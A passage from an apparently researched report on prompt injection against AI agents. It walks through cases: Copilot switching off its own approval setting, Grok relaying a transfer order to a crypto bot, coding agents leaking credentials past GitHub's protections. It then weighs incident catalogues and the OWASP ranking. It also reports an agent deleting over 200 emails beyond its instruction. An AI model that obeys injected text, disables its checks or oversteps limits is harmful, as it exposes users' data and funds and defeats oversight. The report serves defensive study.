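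The command should have needed the developer's approval, but Copilot could change the setting that required approval. An approval step protects against injection only if the agent cannot switch it off, and an agent that can edit its own configuration may have many ways to do so. The researcher found other files that Copilot could alter to run code, and noted that one agent might rewrite another's settings in the same project.

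With this access, an attacker could have stolen passwords or installed ransomware. The researcher also described how malware might copy the instructions into the developer's other projects and spread when colleagues downloaded them, though no such spread was observed. A version using invisible text worked several times but was unreliable, because models often refused it and VS Code usually warned about the characters.

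This case has no known victim either. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reports Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw and that exploitation was "less likely". Microsoft probably had less evidence than with EchoLeak, since this agent runs commands on developers' own machines. The flaw was also not hard to find. The researcher credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security with reporting it too, and believes that Ari Marzuk discovered it in parallel. Microsoft said it was already tracking the problem.

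The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 12 August as CVE-2025-53773. In the official entry, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although the researcher had demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different program. Microsoft's description calls the flaw "command injection", and the words "prompt injection" appear in the entry only in the web address of a link to the researcher's post. EchoLeak's description uses "Ai command injection", so a search of the descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss both cases.

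In a social media post of 27 November 2025, collected by the vulnerability tracker Intruder, a researcher reported bypassing the fix and said Microsoft had released another under a separate number, CVE-2025-64660, so one line of attack has two entries in the CVE list. The technology news site The Stack reported that in tests by GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks better than the other models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that people had to keep monitoring what the model did.

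### The cryptocurrency transfer relayed by Grok

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users publicly on the social network X. The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot, Bankrbot, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in X posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

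The attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr membership token, which let it make large transfers. A post addressed to Grok then led the chatbot to publish a message that tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens from the wallet. Bankrbot treated this message as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. The attacker moved them to a second wallet, sold them and deleted the X account within minutes. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the attacker never needed the wallet's private keys, the secret codes that normally authorise a transfer.

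The usual account is that the attacker wrote the request in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. This is plausible but uncertain, because CryptoSlate reconstructed the sequence from posts on X, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that the attacker deleted the message before anyone could save it. The transfer is much better documented, because it is on a public blockchain and Bankr confirmed it.

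Estimates of the sum vary, partly because the token's price changes. BeInCrypto gives a rough figure of $150,000 and a value of nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, gives two ranges, $150,000–$200,000 and $155,000–$180,000.

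It is also unclear how much of this the attacker kept. Bankr said about 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was in dispute, which would leave a loss of roughly $35,000 at that day's price. A group called the DRB Task Force described the case as outright theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. According to a report on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, all the funds were returned in other currencies. Even if so, the wallet temporarily lost its tokens, and the price of DRB crashed before it recovered. The OECD's monitor classifies the event as an AI incident with realized harm to property.

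Bankr says a prompt injection got Grok to issue the transfer instruction, but that was only part of the cause. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies so that one language model could not pass an injection to another. The developers dropped this safeguard when they rewrote the software. Had they kept it, Grok would still have published a strange message, but the tokens would not have moved. The design also helped the attacker by letting a stranger expand what the wallet could do by sending it a gift.

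The injection was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and either it or Bankr's missing check could reasonably be listed in a catalogue that allows one root cause per event. Which system the attacker injected is also open to doubt. If Grok was asked for a translation and supplied one, it did what its user wanted. The clearer failure is then Bankrbot's, because it treated a stranger's text, which Grok had only passed on, as an order from the wallet's owner. That would be an indirect injection delivered through another chatbot.

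Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case too. None of the five current models in their main tests made the transfer, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small and older model, did. They take this as a sign that current models no longer make the mistake, although a live service made it in May 2026. Their conclusion may not extend to Grok, which was not among the five, and nobody can check the reconstruction against the attacker's deleted message.

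Bankr responded by blocking messages from Grok again, more strictly than before. It also let users turn off actions triggered by replies on X and limit which IP addresses and API keys can operate a wallet. Neither the AI Incident Database's entry nor the OECD's gives a CVE number. The case became public mainly because the transfer was visible on a blockchain and a social network.

### Three coding agents on GitHub

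The last case involves three products with the same weakness. GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, lets projects run automated tasks whenever someone proposes a change (a "pull request") or reports a problem (an "issue"). Some projects use AI agents for these tasks and give them access to passwords and keys. In a public project, strangers can write the text that the agents read.

The security engineer Aonan Guan first showed that this combination was dangerous in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. He published the results on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). All three agents leaked credentials through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no outside server.

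| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | How the credentials got out | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The agent published them as a "security finding" or left them in a log | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of an issue | The agent posted a key in public | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
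| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | The agent included them, in encoded form, in a proposed change | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents could start as soon as the attacker posted the text. The attack on Copilot Agent needed someone at the project to assign the issue to the agent, but that person would see only a harmless request. GitHub had added three protections around this agent, and Guan got past all of them. The first filtered credentials out of the commands that the agent ran, but other processes on the same machine still held them. The second scanned the agent's changes for secrets but didn't recognise encoded ones. The third was a firewall that blocked connections to unapproved sites, but GitHub was approved, so the attacker could download the proposed change from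 there.

An attacker could have obtained the project's keys for AI services, its GitHub access tokens and any other secret available to the automated task. Not every project with such an agent was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests from outside copies of a project. Guan notes that some projects override this default but does not estimate how many.

His account describes demonstrations, and no victim is known. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) explains that after taking the secrets, an attacker could change the pull request's title back to something innocent, close the request and delete the agent's message. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that no attack occurred than it is for EchoLeak, where one company ran the whole service and could search for attacks centrally.

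The vendors disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic rated it critical but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation now advises using the tool only on trusted pull requests. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After he used the product's code to show that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of theft, the company reopened the report and paid him.

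The repairs were narrow. Guan argues that blocking one command achieves little when other commands can read the same data, and that an agent should have only the tools its job requires. He told SecurityWeek, in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix but expected the method to work with different wording. Google gave its agent new instructions but left its tools unchanged.

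Guan's account confirms the bounties and gives the numbers of his reports to the three companies, but it does not discuss CVEs. The evidence that no CVE exists comes from the press. Lyons, who interviewed him for The Register, reported in April 2026 that none of the vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none of them answered her questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports the same. The warning in Anthropic's documentation is public, but it won't reach people who installed the tool earlier and have no reason to reread the instructions. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out.

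### What a case can establish about frequency

One success is enough to prove that an attack is possible. The vendors' confirmations make the evidence strong in all four cases, and the details show which defences failed. EchoLeak, for example, showed that a classifier and a link filter together may not keep an assistant from leaking data. The Grok transfer proves that an injection can contribute to a real loss.

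A case report cannot show how often attacks happen, because it normally omits the numbers of exposures and attempts. Aim's researchers spent about three months analyzing Copilot, and they rejected or improved several routes before they had one that needed no click. Their success is little guide to how an ordinary criminal's first email would have fared. No one knows how many people had tried to get money out of Grok's wallet before one succeeded.

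Collecting more cases does not solve this. Kumar and colleagues warn that the counts in their registry cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. Embrace The Red, the blog behind the GitHub Copilot case, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main sample, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without the blog, the registry might contain far fewer attacks but just as many cases of realized harm.

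## Incident catalogues: prompt injection's share of reported events

Prompt injection's share of incidents can be calculated from a catalogue, but not from a single case, because a catalogue's compilers collect many events under the same rules. The result is a share of the reports they found and accepted, not of all uses of AI systems. Two catalogues from 2026 cover AI agents, and only one gives counts for prompt injection. In that catalogue, prompt injection accounts for 3% of incidents that caused harm in the wild and 85% of attacks that researchers demonstrated. In catalogues of AI harm in general, attacks of every kind on AI systems make up less than a tenth of the total.

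### How a report becomes a record

Wang and colleagues used AI models to find and check their cases. In the first of six rounds of web searches, eight searchers each covered one area of agent use. Later rounds used fixed queries that others can repeat. After merging duplicates and applying written inclusion rules, the team had 253 incidents, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

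News stories sometimes blame an agent for something that people did, so another model compared each incident with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a researcher's disclosure. It confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two was a story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

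The team removed another 45 of the 244 verified incidents because it wanted to rebuild cases offline and test their causes. An incident stayed in only if the agent had chosen the harmful action and reproducing it would not require training a model. These rules exclude failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. The 199 eligible incidents therefore leave out break-ins that criminals carry out with their own agents, although many people would call those AI security incidents.

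Kumar and colleagues worked mostly by hand. They searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a source they could open and a sentence quoted from it, and did not count 52 leads without such support. Their scope is wider than that of Wang and colleagues because it includes physical systems that act on their own, AI systems that were only the target of an attack, and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output.

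Both catalogues count each event once, regardless of size. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a security test at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one of them had opened. Of these agents, 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues count this as one incident, as they do the deletion of one family's photographs.

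### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

Wang and colleagues had AI models assign each incident one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. The most common is "untrusted instruction", where the agent followed text from a web page, an email or another untrusted channel as if it were an instruction. It accounts for 82 of the 199 incidents, or 41%. The next two, with 27 incidents each, are "unchecked authority", where an agent takes a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm, and "goal overreach", where it leaves the scope of its task.

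The 41% figure combines groups of incidents with very different causes. In 89 incidents, researchers demonstrated an attack on a shipped product, and 76 of those attacks (85%) were prompt injection. The injection disclosed data in 44 cases and changed a system without authorisation in 27. A further 72 incidents caused harm in the wild, and only two of those (3%) were prompt injection. The remaining 38 came from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports about attack campaigns.

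The overall share therefore depends heavily on how many demonstrations researchers publish. If they had published half as many, with the same mix of causes, and incidents outside tests had stayed the same, the share would have been about 28% instead of 41%.

Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite connected to a live database. Acting on the wrong target caused 23 of the 72 incidents, and unchecked authority caused 21. The most common result was lost data. One user had told an assistant built on OpenClaw, a personal agent, to only suggest emails to delete. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

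That leaves ten harmful incidents with an attacker. Prompt injection was a minority even among these, with two cases, but ten incidents are too few to say much about the proportion. The small count also makes the 3% figure unreliable, since two more confirmed cases would nearly double it.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar divide between demonstration and harm. They recorded how each event became public and, separately, whether a real party had suffered a consequence. Only five of the 285 records from research demonstrations and responsible disclosures, in which the finder reports a flaw to the vendor, involved realized harm. Realized harm occurred in 179 of the other 202 records, which covered attacks or misuse in the wild and "safety failures", in which no adversary triggered the event.

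The five exceptions show that a demonstration can have victims. In one, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In another, Microsoft's Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories and working credentials from its cache.

It is harder to tell how many of the 487 records were prompt injections. Kumar and colleagues sorted how events began into eight families and separated direct from indirect injection, but their paper gives no total for either. A further 113 records fell into a family called "other". The published counts do show that deliberate injection caused at most 97 (53%) of the 184 records with realized harm, because the other 87 were safety failures. The true number is probably far lower, since those 97 also include misuse, malicious software components and conventional hacking.

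The two catalogues differ on how often harm involves an attacker. Safety failures make up 47% of the realized harm in the registry, whereas 86% of harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue had no attacker. This gap is more likely to come from the registry's inclusion of people who misuse their own agents than from its wider scope. Restricting the registry to generative systems that took the action themselves still leaves safety failures at only 34 of 81 harmful records, or 42%. The dates may also contribute, since the registry's records go back to 2022 and most of the accidents Wang and colleagues found are from 2026.

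Cataloguers can also disagree about whether an event did harm. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes flaws that the firm Capsule Security found in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, two products for building company agents. An attacker could extract corporate data by typing into a public form. The entry classifies this as direct harm to property and organisational security, on the ground that the flaws were "exploited in practice", but its summary mentions researchers and patches and no victim. Kumar and colleagues would code such a case as demonstrated, and under the OECD's own definition it would be at most a hazard unless it had caused actual harm.

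### Accidents have grown faster than attacks

In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 50 of 63 incidents in 2025 involved an attacker, compared with 59 of 136 in the first ten months of 2026. The share fell because incidents without an attacker rose from roughly one a month to nearly eight, while attacks rose only from about four a month to about six.

These counts cover attackers of every kind, so they do not show whether prompt injection became more or less common. They also do not show why accidents increased. People may have given more agents access to live systems, or journalists may have become more interested in what agents destroy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about.

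Accidents are also easier to notice than attacks. Someone whose database disappears knows at once and may complain in public. A company that loses data to an attack like EchoLeak may never find out, and companies that do find out seldom publicise it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Meta mentioned prompt injection in its annual report of January 2026, but only as something that might happen to its agents.

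The figure of two out of 72 therefore covers only cases that came to light, and the real share could well be higher. There are probably fewer hidden cases where an attack leaves a public trace. Cryptocurrency thefts show up on a blockchain, as the transfer relayed by Grok did, yet Wang and colleagues found only four untrusted-instruction incidents of any kind, including demonstrations, among payment and trading agents. The record is weakest for silent theft of company documents.

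### The influence of publishers, products and labels

Most demonstrations in the registry that Kumar and colleagues describe come from a few prolific publishers. Enkrypt AI warns on the registry's website, *Agent Incident Registry*, that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

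They tested how much individual publishers affect their main sample of 336 records, of which 81 (24%) involve realized harm. Without the blog Embrace The Red, their largest source, the share is 81 of 261, or 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 67 of 166, or 40%, because that removes about half the sample but only 14 of the harmful records. If many of the removed records are demonstrations of prompt injection, such as the blog's attack on GitHub Copilot, then injection's share would fall as the share of harm rises. Injection's share could therefore also fall because a researcher stopped blogging, even if attacks had not declined.

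The share also depends on the mix of products. In the catalogue of Wang and colleagues, untrusted instructions are the root cause of 15 of the 17 incidents with enterprise agents and 12 of the 17 with browser agents. Both kinds of agent routinely read other people's documents and web pages. Among coding agents, the largest group, untrusted instructions are the root cause of 27 of 67 incidents, and agents in this group also deleted or overwrote the wrong thing 21 times. None of the 30 incidents in vendors' evaluation environments involved untrusted instructions. Without those 30, the overall share would be 82 of 169, or 49%.

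Prompt injection's share can rise further depending on how related labels are counted. Wang and colleagues use a separate label, "untrusted component", for tools and software packages that were malicious or that changed after the user approved them. Some of these components run harmful code. Others contain a hidden instruction in the description that the model reads, which is a form of prompt injection. Counting all 21 as prompt injection would be too broad, but it would bring the total to 103 of 199, or 52%. The choice of label therefore determines whether prompt injection accounts for most of the catalogue.

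### Catalogues of all AI harm

General catalogues include many incidents that could never involve prompt injection, such as biased hiring tools, false chatbot answers and car accidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database, takes reports from the public and from experts. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the database's incidents into seven domains of risk. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), a study of severity, uses an export from 10 June 2026. Of the 1,498 incidents in that export, 112 (7.5%) are in the privacy and security domain.

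Prompt injection can account for only part of that 7.5%. The AI Incident Database site divides the domain into two subdomains. One covers attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in the systems, their hardware and their development tools. The other covers privacy, including systems that leak or infer personal data without being attacked. The site also shows an earlier, smaller set of classifications, in which 76 of 988 incidents (7.7%) were privacy and security incidents. The number of such incidents has since grown by almost half, but their share has hardly changed because the rest of the database grew about as fast.

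Much of that growth came from "malicious actors", the largest domain, with 567 incidents in the June export. Despite its name, the tracker's definitions put most prompt injection elsewhere. The domain covers people who use an AI system against somebody else, such as a criminal who makes a fake video of a celebrity to sell a worthless investment. The criminal doesn't need a weakness in any AI application, because the video generator works as intended. Prompt injection instead turns an AI system against its own developer or user.

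Deepfakes and fraud dominate the incidents caused by malicious actors. In an older edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 malicious-actor incidents fell under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a category that includes impersonation and humiliating or sexual images. Those 329 were about 27% of all incidents in the tracker at the time. Malicious actors accounted for 35% of incidents overall but 57% of those from 2025. Generating deepfake video is the most common primary purpose of the AI systems involved.

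Each new scam recorded therefore lowers the share of every other category. Leaving the malicious-actor domain out of the June export would raise the privacy and security share from 7.5% to 12%. The effect is likely to be strong in a database that relies on public reports, because a deepfake scam has a victim who can describe it and a video that a newspaper can show.

Some events fit more than one category. The Grok case could count as privacy and security, because an attacker exploited a weakness in two connected AI systems, or as fraud, because the attacker did so to take someone else's money. A classifier that must choose one domain could choose either, so prompt injection's share could exceed 7.5%. The MIT AI Risk Repository advises treating patterns in the tracker as indicative, because people report incidents voluntarily and the language model still misclassifies some of them.

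*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started with 683 million records, mostly news articles, and used keywords and a language model to pick out about 265,000 reports of specific AI risk events. Grouping reports of the same event produced 54,386 incidents. The category "AI system security vulnerabilities and attack" has a share of 9.09%, behind lack of capability or robustness (19.78%), cyberattacks and weapons (18.16%), fraud and manipulation (11.75%) and false information (11.08%).

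The percentages are less precise than their two decimal places imply. The model that labelled the incidents scored 0.58 for these detailed categories on a test set, where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts. An incident can carry several labels, and Zhang and colleagues give percentages without counts. The grouping process also tends to split events, producing 476 groups from 351 known incidents in a test, so some events are probably counted more than once. About two-thirds of the reports on specific events come from a commercial collection of Chinese news. The data end in 2025, before most of the agent incidents that Wang and colleagues found.

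Two quite different methods give similar results. Privacy and security account for 7.5% of incidents in a database of public submissions, and security alone accounts for 9.09% in a large news archive. Prompt injection is an unknown fraction of each. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and gave security weaknesses and attacks their own label. For their main comparison, however, they grouped that label with false information and ordinary malfunctions. That suits a study of what companies disclose, but the combined result doesn't show the share of attacks, which a reader would have to work out from the individual labels.

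The published figures measure the following:

| Source | Share | Numerator | Denominator | Inclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all incidents | 41% | 82 with an untrusted instruction as root cause | 199 | Agent took a harmful action by its own choice; demonstrations on shipped products count |
| Wang and colleagues, demonstrations | 85% | 76 prompt injections | 89 | Researchers showed the attack on a shipped product |
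| Wang and colleagues, harm in the wild | 3% | 2 prompt injections | 72 | Agent caused harm outside a test |
| Kumar and colleagues, realized harm | At most 53% | At most 97, all harm except safety failures | 184 | A real party suffered a consequence |
| Giudici and colleagues, from the MIT tracker | 7.5% | 112 privacy and security incidents | 1,498 | Any incident in the AI Incident Database export |
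| AI Incident Database, earlier classifications | 7.7% | 76 privacy and security incidents | 988 | Any classified incident in the database |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.09% | Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them; no count given | 54,386, with several labels possible for each | News reports of a specific AI risk event |

### Two claims about most or many incidents

Another often-repeated figure, 35%, comes from a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI, which attributed that share of AI security incidents to simple prompts. The figure covers only security incidents, so it doesn't measure prompt injection's share of all AI incidents, most of which involve bias, errors or deepfakes. "Simple prompts" is also a broader category than deliberate prompt injection attacks on applications, because it can include users who talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. The older edition of the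 MIT tracker also contains an unrelated 35%, which is the share of malicious actors, most of them fraudsters.

In June 2026 OWASP made the stronger claim that prompt injection drives most security failures of agents. Wang and colleagues' counts support this if "security failure" means any reported attack, including demonstrations. Of the 109 incidents in their catalogue that involved an attacker, 78 to 82 (72% to 75%) were prompt injection. The range depends on whether one counts four untrusted-instruction incidents that were neither demonstrations nor harm in the wild.

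OWASP's claim does not hold for known harm. Only two of the ten harmful incidents with an attacker were prompt injection, and if "security failure" also includes accidental deletions and leaks, the share falls to two of 72. The claim is a reasonable guide for a team deciding which attacks to test before releasing an agent, since injection is the attack researchers most often get to work. An insurer who relied on it would predict the wrong losses, because most of the harm on record came from agents that nobody had attacked.

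## Vulnerability databases: why the top-ranked risk has few records

OWASP's list of risks shows a similar gap between what experts fear and what the records contain. In August 2026, prompt injection came first in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications for the third time running. When two of the project's leaders, Lambros and Wilson, checked the candidates for the list against public records, prompt injection came 12th of 20. OWASP says this is because good defences keep successful attacks out of the record. However, most of these records are software advisories, and a vendor may not publish one for a prompt injection flaw or may describe the flaw as something else.

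### A vote and a database search

The list rests mainly on practitioners' judgement. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of expert contributors, but only about 29 people answered the survey behind the ranking. They scored 20 candidate risks by importance. Ten candidates came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the project merged into broader ones.

To test the vote, Lambros and Wilson searched the CVE list, GitHub's advisory database and the Open Source Vulnerabilities database for AI-related keywords. They added reports from AIAAIC, which documents harms and controversies involving AI. This gave them 7,714 records, of which they could label 6,639. Of the labelled records, 6,297 (95%) came from the three vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

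An engineer cited by the security company ReversingLabs holds that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm. That can be true of the AIAAIC reports, but the other 95% of the records may not involve a victim.

Three language models read each record and either assigned it to one of the 20 candidates or marked it as out of scope. They made mistakes, so Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts using two measures. Precision is the share of records under a label that belong there. Recall is the share of records belonging to a category that received its label. In its simplest form, the correction is:

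**true records ≈ labelled records × precision ÷ recall**

Suppose the models put 100 records in a category, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. Then 90 of the labels are right, and those 90 are 45% of the records that belong in the category, so the true total is about 200.

Lambros and Wilson estimated precision and recall from human-checked records, including 1,200 labelled by a single reviewer. Because these estimates are uncertain, they used a statistical model to draw 16,000 sets of plausible values and ranked the candidates in each. A candidate's place in the data is the median of its ranks, and its 90% interval contains the middle 90% of them.

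The paper wrongly states that low precision calls for a large upward correction. Low precision on its own means that a count is too high, and only low recall raises the estimate. The error matters little for prompt injection, where precision was 93%, but it makes the results for some other categories harder to interpret.

The correction is weakest for the AIAAIC reports. Nobody measured precision there, so the model starts from an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 candidates, it also assumes an average recall of about 1%. At those averages, one labelled report stands for about 50 real ones, so a risk that appears mainly in the news could rise a long way because of a few reports.

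### How the two rankings became one list

OWASP's method converts the vote and the data to a common scale, then weights the vote at 75% and the data at 25%. It ranks three candidates by the vote alone because the records give no usable estimate of their recall. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. With these weights, the data can move a risk up or down the list but can rarely overturn a strong vote.

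In the combined ranking, prompt injection reached the top three in 99% of the draws and sensitive information disclosure did so in 95%. Prompt injection ranks first if the calculation uses the size of each score, but disclosure ranks first if it uses only the ranks. Lambros and Wilson therefore treat them as joint leaders, although the official list has to put one first.

Excessive agency ranks third on the official list, up from sixth in 2025. It means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. The remaining entries are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as system prompts, weaknesses in the stores from which models retrieve text, and improper handling of model output.

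Prompt injection thus ranks first mostly because practitioners consider it important. They may be right, since they see attempts and private test results that no public database contains. But Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that recent reading and the previous year's list, which had prompt injection at the top, may also influence voters.

### First in the vote, 12th in the data

The vote and the data disagree most about five candidates:

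| Candidate | Place in the vote (interval) | Place in the data (90% interval) | Official 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | 1 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | 7 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | No separate entry |
| Exploitation of Model Context Protocol tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | No separate entry |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | No separate entry |

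Lambros and Wilson measured overall agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. They found a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval is so wide that the two rankings could be unrelated or could agree moderately.

The interval for prompt injection's rank is also very wide, running from 4th, which would support the experts, to 18th, which is near the bottom. The records are therefore weak evidence that the experts overrate it.

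Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to OWASP, prompt injection would miss the top ten if raw incidents alone decided the ranking. Such a ranking must cover more risks than the ten on the official list. To come 12th, prompt injection needs 11 risks ahead of it, and the official list has only nine others, so at least two of those 11 have no entry of their own.

Prompt injection's 12th place is also based on corrected counts. Lambros and Wilson give only ranks for prompt injection, but they do give a raw count for weaponised abuse, 863 records, which shows how much the correction can change. The models marked 2,394 records as out of scope, leaving 4,245 for all 20 candidates, so at most three others can have had 863 or more. Weaponised abuse therefore ranked fourth or higher before the correction and eighth after it. Elsewhere in the paper, Lambros and Wilson write that their classifier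 never marked anything as out of scope. If so, at most six other candidates could have had as many records, and weaponised abuse would still have fallen. Prompt injection may also have moved, in either direction. The labels are in a public repository, so anyone can check.

Misinformation ranks high largely because of the AIAAIC reports, where the correction is weakest. Many of these reports concern deepfakes and AI-generated propaganda, which the models could equally have labelled as weaponised abuse. A few hundred news reports, multiplied by an uncertain factor, may therefore have helped to lower prompt injection's ranking.

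The prompt injection category that came 12th in the data test was also narrower than the entry at the top of the official list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the new edition, that entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video and instructions that persist in an application's memory. In the data test, memory poisoning and the use of images, audio or video to get past safety measures were separate candidates. Some attacks through Model Context Protocol tools are also prompt injections. Combining these might raise prompt injection's rank, though probably not by much if, as Lambros and Wilson write, memory poisoning and tool exploitation have almost no public records.

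Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because none of four language models produced a reliably better order of the candidates when it relabelled a set of test records. They had also used three of the four models for the original labelling, so the test gives the labels only limited support. It also can't show that the practitioners are right, because relabelling can't add attacks that never entered a database.

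### The "defense effect" and its rivals

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", since companies work hard to stop the best-known attack on language models. Invicti goes further and concludes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working". But a low count alone cannot establish that, because the count would also be low if nobody had tried the attack or if nobody had published the results.

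Working exploits are easy to find outside the vulnerability databases. Wang and colleagues found 76 demonstrated injections on shipped products, and one blog supplied 75 of the records in Kumar and colleagues' main sample. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists attacks on the coding agents OpenHands, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot that the researcher behind that blog published on three consecutive days in August 2025. These attacks show that defences had not made public exploits scarce, at least for coding agents at that time, although one skilled researcher's success doesn't show that ordinary criminals would succeed. Lambros and Wilson did not search researchers' blogs, so their data would include such an attack only if it also appeared in one of their four databases.

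Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better models are unlikely to explain the low count. Restrictions around the model may still prevent harm, and OWASP recommends designing applications to assume that someone will eventually fool the model. But even if those restrictions limit the damage, a product whose model follows an injected instruction may still have a flaw worth an advisory.

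Pustozerova and colleagues favour the explanation that few attackers use prompt injection, which accounts for the scarcity of news reports better than the scarcity of advisories. If criminals prefer phishing, few people will suffer from prompt injection and AIAAIC will have little to collect. But researchers can find and report a flaw that no criminal has used, so attackers' preferences affect the advisories only indirectly, for example if companies offer smaller rewards for flaws that nobody exploits.

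The databases probably list some prompt injections by their consequence. Microsoft titled EchoLeak "Information Disclosure" and the GitHub Copilot flaw "Remote Code Execution". Both titles fit other OWASP categories at least as well as prompt injection. The maker of the coding tool Cursor titled an advisory "Arbitrary code execution from Cursor Agent through a prompt injection", which names both the attack and its result. A language model that must assign this advisory to one category could reasonably classify it by either.

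Correcting for recall solves this only if the human reviewer can recognise an injection that the models missed. But the reviewer read the same text as the models, so if an advisory mentions a leak and omits the instruction that caused it, both will probably label it as disclosure. The high precision for prompt injection doesn't rule this out, because precision measures only how many of the records given that label are labelled correctly.

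This also complicates advice about where to spend money. In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Lambros recommends starting with risks that rank high in both the vote and the data, the clearest example being sensitive information disclosure. But prompt injection is a common way to make an assistant disclose information, so a company that follows this advice will have to deal with it anyway.

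In the same post, Lambros explains the low count differently than in his paper with Wilson. A CVE record describes a specific flaw in a specific product, whereas in prompt injection the model works as designed, but on text that should not have been trusted. There may be no faulty version to name or patch to release, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. He concludes that the gap between the vote and the data is partly an artefact of measurement.

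Lambros overstates the obstacle. EchoLeak received a CVE number even though Microsoft runs the service and customers had no version to update, so vendors evidently can assign identifiers to such flaws. But the three companies whose coding agents leaked credentials reportedly assigned none. Whether a flaw gets an identifier therefore depends heavily on the vendor, starting with which reports it accepts.

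### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

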